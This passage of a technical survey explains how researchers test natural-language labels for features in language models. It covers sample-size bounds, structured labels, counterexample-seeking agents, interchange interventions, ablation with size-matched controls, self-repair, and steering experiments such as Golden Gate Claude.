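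The language models didn't appear to exploit the number of marks, and Chen found no evidence that these clues change which features score best. After Chen removed the clues, one model's predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 using the right labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. So the labels contain information, but a score of 0.8 on its own is hard to interpret. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best label-free rule beside it.

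### How many test inputs are enough

A small test gives only a rough estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a label's measured score can be from its true score over all inputs of the same kind. For accuracy on $n$ randomly drawn inputs, the error is at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

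with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same formula works for label precision if $n$ counts only the inputs that fit the label, and for label recall if $n$ counts only the inputs that activate the feature.

With 20 fitting sentences and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.30. Huang and colleagues' average over 300 neurons is much more reliable, but their result for any one neuron could be far from the true value. Reducing the margin to 0.05 requires 738 fitting inputs. The margin is a worst-case bound, so the typical error is smaller.

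Choosing the best of many candidate labels needs more data, because one may score well by luck. Yan and colleagues divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates to cover them all at once. With 1,000 candidates, keeping every accuracy score within 0.05 of its true value takes about 2,120 inputs, and the top-scoring label could still be up to 0.10 less accurate than the best one.

Finding examples of a rare concept by drawing random texts is slow. If one text in 1,000 fits the label, a researcher would need around 738,000 texts to find 738 that fit. Prompting a language model to write them is much easier, but the guarantee then covers only texts that the model would write from that prompt.

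Yan and colleagues also measure whether a label would stay the same if the test data changed. They draw 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and run the labelling method on each. They then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A label is stable if the neuron gets it in nearly every run. If the runs are split among five labels, the researcher should report all five.

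This set is guaranteed to include the right label only if that label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. Yan and colleagues describe a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If nobody lists "hospital markings" as a candidate, "lung opacity" could win all 100 runs.

### Are ordinary words too vague to test?

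Huang and colleagues also object to writing labels in ordinary language. One of GPT-4's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a question mark should activate that neuron. Someone could defend the label either way, by citing "sentence-ending punctuation" if it does or "specifically periods" if it doesn't. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include lasagne. Huang and colleagues suggest using something with exact rules, such as a programming language.

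In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise. In their notation, `[:symbol color:]` matches only the exact string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches forms such as "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches words for particular colours, such as "red". A label can combine these patterns and restrict them to a context. For example, a label for colour words in politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". The median label was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods that use ordinary language.

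Boggust and colleagues describe the structured labels as about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their statistical tests showed that the structured labels were no worse on some measures, including how well generated examples activated the feature, but did not show this for every measure and dictionary. The notation also leaves some vagueness. `[:symbol 54:]` is exact, but someone still has to decide whether "salmon" belongs in the field of colours.

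A simpler reply is to settle the doubtful cases before running the model. A researcher who notes beside the punctuation label that the feature should be inactive on question marks makes the label testable. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced each label with a finite list of words and phrases, and their results show that many vague labels are still precise enough to fail a test. Function names have the same problem. `check_licence` doesn't specify whether the function also accepts trial keys, but an analyst can decide what the name should mean and test that. I would therefore respond to vagueness by writing more careful labels rather than giving up on verbal ones.

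### Agents that try to refute a label

In 2023, OpenAI reported that labels scored better when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the labels based on the neuron's activations. Newer agents repeat this loop many times. Han and colleagues' agent, which uses GPT-5, starts with four possible labels for a feature. For each one, it writes a test text, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or tries a different text.

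They compared the results with Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. In layer 23 of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the share of texts that activated the feature when written from its label rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Scores for predicting activations on existing text rose less, from 0.52 to 0.68. The measure with the larger gain resembles the agent's own test and favours narrow labels. For example, the label "can't" will pass more easily than "n't", even if the feature sometimes responds to other contractions.

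*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each label on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 matched ones that shouldn't. An agent ranks the competing labels on seven measures and revises them where they scored worst. One feature's original label was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, but all four revisions identified informal French.

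The overall results are less convincing. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but each original label competed with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. These figures therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the original, although cases like the French one show that some are.

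Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used counterexamples to test a more ambitious label. Earlier researchers had called features "reasoning features" if they were more active on worked solutions than on other text. Worked solutions contain many phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so such a feature might respond only to the wording.

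In each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text. This noticeably increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. The increase was large for 23% to 66% of the 100.

Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples to the label "reasoning" for 248 of the remaining features. It proposed a pattern that each feature might respond to, wrote text with the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern while keeping the logic. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. The model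 had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

A capable model given ten rounds of searching could probably find exceptions to many useful labels too. The counterexamples from Ma and colleagues are more damaging because they often support a simpler label. For instance, some features activated on openers like "Let's break down" in text with no reasoning, and stayed inactive when reasoning was reworded without such phrases. The study tested single features chosen for their activation differences, so it leaves open whether a model represents reasoning across many features.

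### A correct label on an unused feature

All of these tests measure only the feature's activation, so they can't show whether the model uses what the feature encodes. Puri and colleagues make this point about their own test, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) calls features that respond selectively but have no effect when ablated "selective-but-inert". *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses toy models with known features, notes that even a perfect match between a dictionary direction and a true feature doesn't show that changing the direction would change the model's behaviour.

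Suppose a model's internal state contains two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that both equal the year in the prompt, and the model calculates its answer from $y$ alone. A feature that measures $x$ is correctly labeled "the year", and it would pass every test with chosen inputs. Changing the year in the prompt from 2023 to 2000, for example, changes both the feature and the answer. More prompts can't show whether the answer depends on $x$, because $x$ and $y$ are equal on all of them. To find that out, the researcher has to change $x$ without changing $y$.

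An interchange intervention does this by running the model on one input while giving the feature the value it had on another. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y stands for a year:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
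3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should be 2001. If it is still 2024, the swap has failed.

Interchange accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the predicted answer. The two prompts in a pair should have different correct answers, since otherwise a swap that did nothing would count as a success. The model also has to answer the original prompts correctly, or the test would measure its knowledge of years as well.

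Huang and colleagues applied this test to groups of GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked them to the relevant concept, swapped different percentages of neurons from the top of the ranking, and compared the results with swaps of randomly chosen neurons.

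On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they beat chance. A third method, which chose neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts, did much better than the labels on every task. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping them all, so there were neurons that mattered, and choosing by label mostly missed them. The comparison favors the tracking method a little, because it used the test prompts themselves, which GPT-4 had never seen.

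Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's value changed the answer as predicted. Some of the labels may still be right. When one neuron gets its value from the 2000 prompt, the rest of the network still contains information about 2023, which may outweigh it. A neuron might also matter in tasks they didn't try. A successful swap is therefore much stronger evidence for a label than a failed swap is against it.

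Agents can now run these experiments too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a role for a component and writes down which result would support or refute the proposal. The agent then writes and runs the code for the intervention, which may be an interchange or an ablation. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent must propose another. Writing the prediction down first makes it harder to reinterpret a vague label to fit the result.

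## Testing a feature label by ablation

An interchange intervention needs a second prompt on which the feature has a different value and the model gives a different answer. Such a prompt is easy to construct when the feature represents a year, but much harder when its label is something like "sarcasm". Ablation needs only one prompt. Researchers switch the feature off and check whether the model gets worse at what the label describes.

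### Switching a feature off

Suppose a feature has activation $z$ on some token, and let $d$ be its direction. The feature then contributes $zd$ to the internal state $h$ at that token. Zero-ablation removes this contribution:

$$h_{\text{zero}} = h - z\,d$$

Mean-ablation instead replaces the activation with $\bar z$, the feature's average over a reference set of texts:

$$h_{\text{mean}} = h + (\bar z - z)\,d$$

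If $h = (20, 5)$, $d = (3, 1)$ and $z = 4$, zero-ablation gives $(8, 1)$. If the average activation is 0.5, mean-ablation gives $(9.5, 1.5)$. Both leave unchanged the part of the state that the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so its errors don't add to the damage.

The two methods also differ on tokens where the feature is inactive. Zero-ablation changes nothing there, while mean-ablation adds $(1.5, 0.5)$, a small amount of the feature, to unrelated text. A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most inputs, so zero is usually the more natural value for it. A neuron may rarely output zero, and zeroing it can put the model in a state that no input would produce. Resample ablation uses the feature's value on another, randomly chosen input. This keeps the value realistic, but the result depends on the input chosen. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which compares ablation with studies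 of brain lesions, lists all three methods and a fourth that adds random noise.

Zero-ablation resembles overwriting a call in a program with an instruction that sets the result to 0. A programmer wrote the caller to handle a 0, which might mean that a key is invalid, but nobody designed a network's later layers to handle a missing feature, so they may produce strange output for reasons unrelated to the label. An ablated network also usually just shifts its probabilities, whereas a patched program tends to crash or take a different branch, so researchers have to decide how large a shift counts as evidence for the label.

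### What should change and what shouldn't

If "French text" is the right label for a feature and the model relies on that feature, ablating it should make the model worse at French but not at English or Python. Testing only French would prove little, because almost any large disturbance makes a model worse at French.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of ablation's effect on text that contains the concept to its effect on text that doesn't. For two easy concepts, French text and Python code, ablating up to ten of the most selective features together had almost no effect on other text. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) instead ablates the features associated with one class of text and checks that the probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes still work. This is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the features, because a probe reads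 the model's internal state, not its answers.

Researchers also need to compare the result with the effects of ablating other features. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature causal only if ablating it has a large enough effect, one that is specific to the concept and exceeds the effect of ablating features that are active about equally often. The comparison excludes features that are active on nearly everything, because ablating one of those does broad damage.

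*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows why the comparison is useful. When researchers steer Llama-3.3-70B, it occasionally corrects itself partway through an answer. Ablating 26 features associated with this behaviour reduced its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random sets of 26 features, matched for how often and how strongly they activate, gave 4.2%. Removing an arbitrary set of 26 active features therefore doesn't suppress self-correction. But the random sets still moved the rate by 0.4 points, so a one-point drop isn't overwhelming evidence.

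Removing a random feature may have a much smaller effect because it changes the internal state less. To control for size, researchers can shuffle the numbers in the original change, which gives an edit of the same size that points in a different direction. In the example above, zero-ablation adds $(-12, -4)$ to the state, and the shuffled version adds $(-4, -12)$.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) applied this control to whole blocks of image-recognition models, using 50,000 test images. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean-ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled edits did practically the same damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and 0.016 points (90% confidence interval). In another model, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled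 ones, so the control can detect a block whose content matters. Without the control, someone could have assigned specific functions to MambaVision's blocks based on damage that almost any edit of that size would cause.

### Why activations don't determine the effect

Researchers usually choose features to ablate by finding ones whose activations rise and fall with some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this kind of evidence doesn't, in general, determine what an ablation will do.

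The earlier example of a model that stores the year twice, as $x$ and $y$, shows how the proof works. Suppose its output is

$$F = y + c\,(x - y)$$

for some fixed number $c$. Because $x - y$ is always zero, the output is always the year, whatever $c$ is. Now set $x$ to zero on a prompt about the year 2000. The output changes by $-2000c$. If $c = 0$, nothing happens. If $c = 1$, the output falls by 2,000, and if $c = -1$, it rises by 2,000. All three models have identical activations and outputs on every natural prompt. No correlation, probe or set of activating examples could tell a researcher which of them they have, or even whether ablating $x$ would raise or lower the output.

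The general proof uses the same trick. Natural prompts move the internal state in some directions but not others. Let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between observed states, and let $h_1$ be one of those states. Guo and colleagues add a term to the model's output:

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

The extra term is zero on every observed state, so it leaves the data unchanged. But if an ablation changes the state by $\bar u$ on average, the term changes the ablation's average effect by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. If $\bar u$ points even partly in a direction that the prompts never covered, a suitable choice of $\zeta$ can make the effect any number. In the example with the two years, $\zeta = (c, -c)$.

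The proof treats the network as an unknown function that could include any such extra term. It doesn't show that correlations are usually misleading in trained networks, and it doesn't apply if the prompts cover every direction in which the ablation moves the state. In practice, the prompts may cover few of those directions. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions that a group covered.

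Anyone who has the network's weights can escape the problem by running the ablation. They can also estimate its effect from the gradient, a list of slopes showing how quickly the output changes as each number in the internal state increases. One backward pass through the network gives the whole list. If the edit is $\Delta$ and the gradient is $\nabla F$, the estimate is

$$\Delta \cdot \nabla F.$$

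For the edit $(-12, -4)$ and a gradient of $(0.01, 0.02)$, the estimate is $-0.12 - 0.08 = -0.20$. This assumes the slopes stay constant throughout the edit, which is a better assumption for small edits than for large ones.

### "In Turkey, people commonly speak"

Given this prompt, the model Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". Guo and colleagues used a statistical method called FDFI to rank features by how well their activations predicted the model's answers to questions about countries' languages. The method selected 39 features. They then separately zero-ablated the features ranked first and 23rd at every token except the first.

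| Prompt | Answer | Before ablation | Without top-ranked feature | Without 23rd-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Turkey, people commonly speak | Turkish | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Most people in Lebanon speak | Arabic | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
| Italy's most widely spoken language is | Italian | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer to the Turkish question, although it changed the internal state four times as much as removing the other feature did. The output was almost insensitive to changes in that direction. Measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the other, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

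Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature had a larger effect, but it made "Turkish" more likely. With the label "the language of a country", one would expect the opposite. On this prompt, the feature was therefore lowering the probability of the answer, perhaps by favouring a different one.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required features picked by gradient to have larger effects than those picked by FDFI. The example illustrates how the two methods can disagree but doesn't show how often they do.

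### How well gradients and probes predict ablations

The main experiments covered four models, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, and 11 tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and kept another 1,755 for testing. They zero-ablated the selected features one at a time and compared the change in the correct answer's log-probability with two predictions. One came from the gradient on that prompt and the other from a linear probe, which learned how the answer's log-probability varied with the internal state along the feature's direction at the last token.

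| Model | Ablations | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The scoring explains much of why the probe appears to do worse than chance. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a miss. They also tried probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt, which rarely predicted zero. Their predictions still differed in sign from the gradient in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe, and they usually overestimated the size of the effect. The 17% to 35% figures therefore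 exaggerate how inaccurate probes are, but averaging over tokens doesn't fix the problem.

Guo and colleagues divide the probe's error into three parts. One arises because the output can curve, so a slope fitted across many prompts differs from the slope at any one of them. Another arises because a probe on $x$ also measures the effects of everything that varies with $x$, including $y$, while the ablation changes only $x$.

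The third part matters when a feature is active on the same prompts where the model is sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on one prompt in ten and is inactive on the rest, and the output's slope with respect to the activation is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 10 on that prompt, which is an average drop of 1 across all ten. Multiplying the average activation (1) by the average slope (0.1) gives a drop of only 0.1. For 52% of the selected features in GPT-2, the part of the estimated effect that this calculation misses was larger than the part it captures. In the other three models, the figure was 17% to 39%.

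Gradients also predicted the effects of steering. For each task, Guo and colleagues took the features with the largest probe coefficients and steered by a small amount in both directions. The gradient had the right sign in all 380 cases, while the probe's coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. This test favors gradients, since a slope is accurate for small enough steps, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the steps were as large as the feature's highest activation, the gradient still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that size, its estimate was off by more than half in 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and how they chose the features.

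The last experiment tested whether gradients help choose features. Guo and colleagues picked sets of up to ten features per task by various methods and ablated each set on prompts they hadn't used to choose it. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation. Their effects were also larger than those of the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage could be due to chance.

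This makes it practical to screen thousands of features by gradient and run real ablations on the promising ones. The screening finds features that affect an answer, such as the one that held back "Turkish", but it can't show that their labels are right.

### When a correct label fails

If a program checks the licence at start-up and again whenever the user saves a file, patching out one check leaves the other working. Networks often have similar redundancy. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept among several features, so ablating one of three features for French text could leave the model's French almost intact.

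Later parts of a network can also compensate for an ablated part. The best-known case involves attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Three heads help GPT-2 complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John". Ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 points because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

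McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of a seven-billion-parameter language model. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. The model's developers hadn't switched off random parts of it during training, a technique that would encourage a network to develop backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to some compensation, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Occasionally the compensation exceeded the loss.

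Some of this repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before a model calculates its output, it divides its final internal state by a measure of that state's size. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero-ablation distorted the size most, and for one head it sometimes raised the score of the correct word. They therefore recommend avoiding zero-ablation or holding the divisor fixed. Their advice concerns attention heads and applies less to sparse autoencoder features, which are normally at zero.

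They also found neurons that partly cancel the effect of an earlier component. Suppose a head adds $x$ to the score of a word, and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the network seems to have repaired most of the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false version. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their normal activation to their activation on the paired statement. They also measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict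 at each step. For 68 of them, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal activation and −1 at the activation on the paired statement, while $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each neuron or direction. The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the 68, so these counteract the main neurons in the intact model and do so less as the signal weakens. On this account, the ablation removes the signal that a permanent counterweight was opposing, rather than activating a backup. The evidence comes mostly from one true-or-false task, although seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2's "Mary" example also behaved as counterweights.

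The same scale shows that zeroing a neuron can do more than remove its information. If its activation is $a_1$ on the original statement and $a_2$ on the paired one, let $m$ be the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to $v$ then corresponds to

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a_1 - m}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. The neutral value is 6, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = (0-6)/(8-6) = -3$, far beyond the false statement's $\lambda = -1$. For a pair with activations of 10 and 2, zero gives $\lambda = -1.5$, so the same ablation is a different intervention on each pair. If a sparse autoencoder feature has activation 8 on one statement and 0 on the other, zero-ablation gives $\lambda = -1$ and is exactly an interchange intervention.

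Redundancy makes a failed ablation weak evidence against a label. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the rest of the network is intact. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main components, and looks for candidates whose effect grows. In the "Mary" example, the method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular.

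The equivalent test for a feature label is to ablate the feature along with others that might carry the same concept. If removing all the features for French text doesn't affect the model's French, that is strong evidence against the claim that the model uses them. Ablating larger groups also requires the size control. In the MambaVision models, removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together. Kousar and Zia needed shuffled edits to show that most of the extra damage depended on what the blocks computed.

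### When a wrong label passes

Ablation can also support a wrong label. Patching out a program's memory allocator would probably stop the licence window from appearing, but it would stop nearly everything else too. Testing other tasks exposes such general damage, but is less reliable when a part does a general job that only some of the tested tasks depend on.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They chose it because engineers already know what every part does. The simulated chip ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

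Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others stopped none. Another 200 each stopped two games, and the remaining 186 each stopped only one. A researcher could have called some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", and that label would have passed a test on unrelated tasks because the other two games still started.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors help carry out simple operations that any program might need, such as adding two numbers. A transistor may matter to one game and not the others only because the games do different things while starting up. The label "Donkey Kong" would then fail on any new program that used the same operation. They suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the chip could run a program that repeats a single operation. If losing a transistor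 broke addition in every program that adds, "part of the adder" would be a much better label.

A feature's label can be misleading in the same way, so ablation tests also need near misses, which are inputs similar to those the label describes. If a feature for all toasts is labeled "wedding toasts", ablating it won't harm the model's performance on tax law or Python, so the label will seem correct. Testing retirement toasts will show that the label is too narrow, because the ablation harms those too.

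## Testing a feature label by steering

To test a feature's label by steering, researchers turn the feature up on a prompt unrelated to its label and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. Steering works on any text, whereas zero-ablating a feature can affect the output only where the feature is already active.

### Size, sign, layer and position

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction $d$ to the internal state $h$:

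$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,d$$

A close relative, clamping, sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $v$. If the activation was $z$, the new state is

$$h_{\text{clamped}} = h + (v - z)\,d,$$

so zero-ablation is clamping with $v = 0$. For $h = (20, 5)$, $d = (3, 1)$ and $z = 4$, steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(26, 7)$, while clamping to 10 gives $(38, 11)$.

The effect of a steering step of size $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the model's internal state. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of that state in three open models and got 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B, 772 for Gemma-2-2B and 35 for Llama-3.1-8B. Along a direction of length one, a step of 100 would be about 6% of the average state length in the Qwen model but nearly three times the average in the Llama model. Researchers therefore usually choose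 $\alpha$ relative to the length of the state or to the feature's highest activation on ordinary text.

A positive $\alpha$ increases the feature's activation, and a negative $\alpha$ can push it below zero, although a sparse autoencoder feature is never negative without intervention.

Steering in a late layer leaves the model little computation to respond with. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 of a nine-billion-parameter model didn't respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how chat models represent the Assistant and the characters it plays, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out layer 29 of a 34-layer model because steering there had little effect.

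Most researchers steer at every token, but the result can depend on which tokens they steer. Danilov and colleagues found features that make the Assistant interrupt its own role-play, but only if the steering covers at least part of the user's next message, so steering only the model's replies would not produce the effect.

### What overwriting a register shows

Steering resembles the debugger test in which an analyst changes a 0 in the return register to 1 and the program unlocks its paid features. That test shows that the rest of the program treats 1 as permission, but not how the function chooses between 0 and 1. A function that chose by the day of the week would pass the same test, because the analyst replaces the return value before the program uses it.

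Steering bypasses whatever normally sets the feature's activation. Successful steering shows that the feature's direction can produce the behaviour in that context, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour this way, or that the feature activates when it should according to its label.

The analyst also has the advantage of knowing what to write, because the register should hold either 0 or 1. Nobody has a list of valid values for a feature, so strong steering may set it to an invalid one, like writing 5,000 to the register.

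### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment began with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also activated on images of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages. The researchers wanted evidence that the bridge is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature has a relevant effect on behaviour.

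For the second claim, Anthropic researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put the steered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

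This is strong evidence that the direction can make Claude talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence for the label. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique from the same period, objects that "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only very high activations, which its author judged by eye to be under 10% of the total. By Anthropic's ratings, the typical text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Steering at ten times the maximum therefore tested the feature at the high end of its range, where the label was already most secure. Clamping it to a tenth of the maximum would have better tested what it does most of the time.

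Another feature in the same study passed a more demanding test. It activated on many kinds of mistake in program code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both results support the label "code errors" over "programming", which would not have predicted either of them.

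### Detecting a concept and producing it

The bridge feature both responds to its concept and produces it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this combination is rare. They gave each feature two scores, both based on a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most strongly.

The input score measures whether the feature activates on those same tokens. If $T$ contains the most strongly activating token from each of up to 100 sentences, then

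$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, the model continues the phrase "In my experience," with and without strong steering. In each case, take the token from $\ell$ that the model ranks highest. Let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

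The bracketed term is close to 1 for a token near the top of the ranking, so a high output score means that steering made a listed token much more probable.

One early-layer feature activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A late-layer feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With well-chosen steering, the model continued "She saw" with text about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

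Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Both scores were low in the layers after that, and the early pattern reversed in the last third. The researchers plotted the two scores against each other instead of counting the features that scored high on both, and most features lie close to one of the axes. About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01.

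Even features with high scores on both measures often produced something other than the concept they detected. Steering a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses", and steering a "long" feature made it write "term". The model continued the text as if it had just read the labelled word, which also explains why "primary" led to "school".

If a label written only from activating inputs is correct, the steered model should behave as if the concept were in the text, but it may not write about the concept. A researcher who expected the "primary" feature to produce the word "primary" would wrongly count "school" as evidence against the label. Conversely, a feature that makes the model write about hair may activate on something else, so the steering result alone doesn't justify the label "detects hair".

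The two scores probably exaggerate the division. A feature that activated reliably on cats and promoted "cute" would have an input score of zero, however well it detected cats. The "hair" feature may also detect passages that are about to mention hair. Early features can affect the output through many later layers without directly promoting any word.

There is better evidence that output scores help researchers choose features for steering. Arad and colleagues tested features from two layers of Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement is based on a comparison with lower results from an earlier study. Prompting the model scored higher than steering with the filtered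 features, at about 1.07. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that activation statistics alone were a suboptimal guide to choosing features, across several tasks and steering methods.

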